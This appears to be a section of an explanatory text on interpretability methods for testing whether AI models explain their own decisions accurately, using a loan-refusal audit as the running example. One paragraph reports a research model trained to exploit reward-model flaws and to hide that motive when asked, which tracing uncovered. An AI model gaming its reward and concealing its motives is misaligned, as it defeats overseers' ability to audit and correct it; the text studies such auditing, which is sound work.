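In the addition example, researchers had to infer the correct explanation from the network. They can avoid this by training a model to decide in a particular way and then asking it how it decides. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

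They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, was always choosing between two apartments. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100. The preferred option was the one with the higher score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each a is the value of an attribute and each w is its weight, much as in the lender's formula. The models were trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker but were not given the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to guess them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

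Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new choices and used their decisions to estimate the weights they were applying. They asked the models to report these weights in separate conversations, so that the models could not see their earlier decisions. Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new decision-makers for whom they had installed no weights, so the models had to infer each one's preferences.

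The correlations between reported and actual weights were:

| Weights the model had to report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which lacked the installed weights, could hardly guess them, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports were more than informed guesses. The improvement in reporting the models' own weights is the most useful result, because nobody can install every preference they might want to ask about. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

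With a correlation of 0.74, the reports account for only about 55% of the variation in the actual weights (0.74² ≈ 0.55). Correlation also ignores scale. If a lender's model reported weights of 6, −8 and −4 when the actual weights were 3, −4 and −2, the correlation would be perfect even though every reported weight was double the actual one. The applicant would learn which factors mattered most but could not calculate the score.

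Plunkett and colleagues estimated the "actual" weights from the models' choices, so the experiment measures fidelity but does not show that the network internally multiplies attributes by weights. They also leave open whether the models introspected, because training on the choices may have taught the models to describe themselves correctly as a side effect.

Researchers can also train a model to have a motive that it will not report. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that a different team had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training also penalised any mention of those flaws, so it did not disclose this motive when asked. By tracing the model's internal computation, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. The model also had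 an odd habit of following a poem with a verse about the poem. Suppressing features linked to the flaws cut the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%. An auditor would have found the motive harder to detect, because these researchers knew about it in advance and the transcoder had been trained on text that described the flaws.

### Training models to explain their own computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about what happens inside a network. They obtained the correct answers from established interpretability methods and tested the models on new cases. They compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained on the same answers, and with an untrained model:

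| Question | Source of the correct answer | Trained on itself | Different model | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | Existing labels for the features | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| What happens to the output if we swap in an activation from another prompt? | Making the swap | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| What happens to the answer if we remove this hint? | Removing the hint | 83 | 58 | 9 |

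For the first question, a language model scored how closely each description matched the label, and the table gives the average score out of 100. For the other two questions, the table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly correct, both about whether the output would change and about what the new output would be.

The swaps used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". If researchers replace an activation for "Paris" with the corresponding one for "Rome", the model may answer "Italy" instead of "France". To predict this change, the explainer needs some information about what that activation does.

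The hint question most resembles the planted-hint tests, but it is easier because the model is asked about the hint directly and doesn't have to mention it unprompted. The untrained model still did badly, predicting a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half of the answers.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, meaning they can learn to explain themselves better than other models can. Their results support a weaker version of this claim. Two close relatives of the model, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, explained the model's features as well as the model itself did. A much larger relative with 70 billion parameters scored 64, then 74 after the researchers trained a component to translate between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage may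 therefore come from similar activations. If so, an assessor could use a closely related model as the explainer.

The feature labels treated as correct answers were imperfect. When Li and colleagues used descriptions to predict where features would be active, the trained model's descriptions gave slightly better predictions than the labels it had learned from. They recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

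### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher runs the other model on a text, copies its activations into the oracle's prompt in place of words, and asks a question in ordinary language. If the text is a loan application, the question might be "What information do these activations contain about where the applicant lives?"

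*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples. An oracle trained on one model can read modified versions of that model without further training. This could help an assessor reviewing a lender that has adapted a public model.

Scoring the answers is difficult. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of publicly released oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes reducing invented answers by asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree. This helps with random errors but doesn't catch mistakes the oracle makes every time.

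An oracle can also miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and points out that a concept may be present in the activations even if the oracle cannot describe it. If an oracle did not mention the postcode, an assessor could not conclude that the lender's model did not use it.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) uses an oracle for comparison. Three-quarters of that oracle's training examples are questions about the user or predictions of surrounding text, 20% are predictions of the model's response, and 5% are predictions of the next step in a chain of thought. Such an oracle may learn to report what information a network holds without learning how the network uses it. It could correctly report that the lender's model had registered a flagged postcode, even if the postcode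 had no effect on the refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the similar point that describing features one at a time does not explain how they combine to produce behaviour. To explain that, researchers need to know how the features are connected.

### Whether the trace is accurate

An attribution graph is also an explanation, so it can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often an uncorrected replacement model chose the same next piece of text as an 18-layer research model. The largest replacement matched it 50% of the time, on a test that excluded the research model's wrong predictions and its most confident ones. The corrected version always agrees with the original, but only because the researchers add whatever it misses, and nobody can interpret these additions.

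Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to features in the corrected replacement and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. The graph was still informative, because the influence it assigned one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

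The method works poorly on some prompts because the researchers copy the attention patterns, so the graph cannot show how the model formed them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph linked its answer, (B), to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Planted-hint tests typically use multiple-choice questions, so this gap affects the cases where a trace would be most useful for checking those tests.

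Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A complete trace would also be too long for most people to use. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence within the graph each pruned version accounted for. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The two-path account of addition is a further simplification that people wrote after studying such a graph.

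### Whether there is only one correct trace

Suppose a lender refers an application to a loan officer when exactly one of two credit agencies approves it. One program could check whether at least one agency approves and whether both do, then refer the application if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another could check whether only the first agency approves and whether only the second does, then refer the application if either check succeeds. The two programs always produce the same result, but an accurate description of how one works would be false of the other.

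Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation can decide between such accounts. They trained a network on this "exactly one" rule, with only two hidden layers of three neurons, so that they could test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. Of these, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

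They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for each one inside the network. They tested each placement of an algorithm in the network with interventions, checking that changing an intermediate value had the same effect in both. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

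Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits had different connections, but they worked on each other's words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of their performance. The differences in connections came from the extraction method and were not evidence of different computations.

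*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and reports that a circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another. A trace of the model's computation for one refused loan might therefore not apply to the next.

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation need not be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people change its behaviour. Interventions can also rule out some explanations, even if several remain. In the Dallas example, the explanation that the model had simply memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not predict that swapping in California features produces "Sacramento". To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use one rule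 or another depending on a cue. In six models where they had confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests told the rules apart.

This reply is convincing for most questions about self-explanations. An assessor who wants to know whether a refusal depended on the postcode only needs to reject explanations that fail, not find the one true description of the network. If suppressing the postcode features turns the refusal into an approval, any explanation that omits the postcode fails. Uniqueness matters more for claims about the model's actual reasoning process, such as "I carried the 1".

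A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly it is tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit could appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate if the evaluator kept every outgoing connection from its components rather than only those the method had selected. Developers who report a circuit's accuracy should therefore state which connections they kept.

### What an assessor could use today

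The methods differ greatly in the access they require:

| Method | Access | Main cost | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stated weights with choices | Ability to query the model | Dozens of choices for each kind of decision | Whether the stated weights predict decisions |
| Train a model to explain itself | Ability to train a copy and see its activations | Tens of thousands of example explanations | Whether it can predict the effects of specific changes |
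| Activation oracle | The model's activations | 10 to 90 GPU-hours of training in published examples | What information the activations contain |
| Attribution graph with interventions | The model's parameters and a transcoder | Training the transcoder, then hours of expert work per prompt | Which internal steps led to one output |

The first method suits an outside assessor best. If the lender used a language model, the assessor could prompt it for the weight it gives each factor and then vary the applications, much as Matton and colleagues vary concepts. If the reported weight for the postcode was zero but the model regularly preferred applicants from unflagged districts over otherwise identical applicants, its explanation would be false.

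Tracing takes much more computing time to set up. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Once the transcoder is trained, an experienced researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, though interventions take additional time.

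An outside assessor can already make this comparison for some small public models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method and that their versions support models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The free program *circuit-tracer* draws the graphs and runs interventions, but it needs a transcoder already trained for the model. For a private model such as Claude, the assessor would need the developer's cooperation.

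Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready their method is for safety audits. Failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that none exists, because there is a significant chance that the method missed it. A positive finding is much stronger evidence. If an assessor traced a refusal to the postcode and reversed it by suppressing the postcode features, the lender could no longer defend a letter that blamed only the missed payment.
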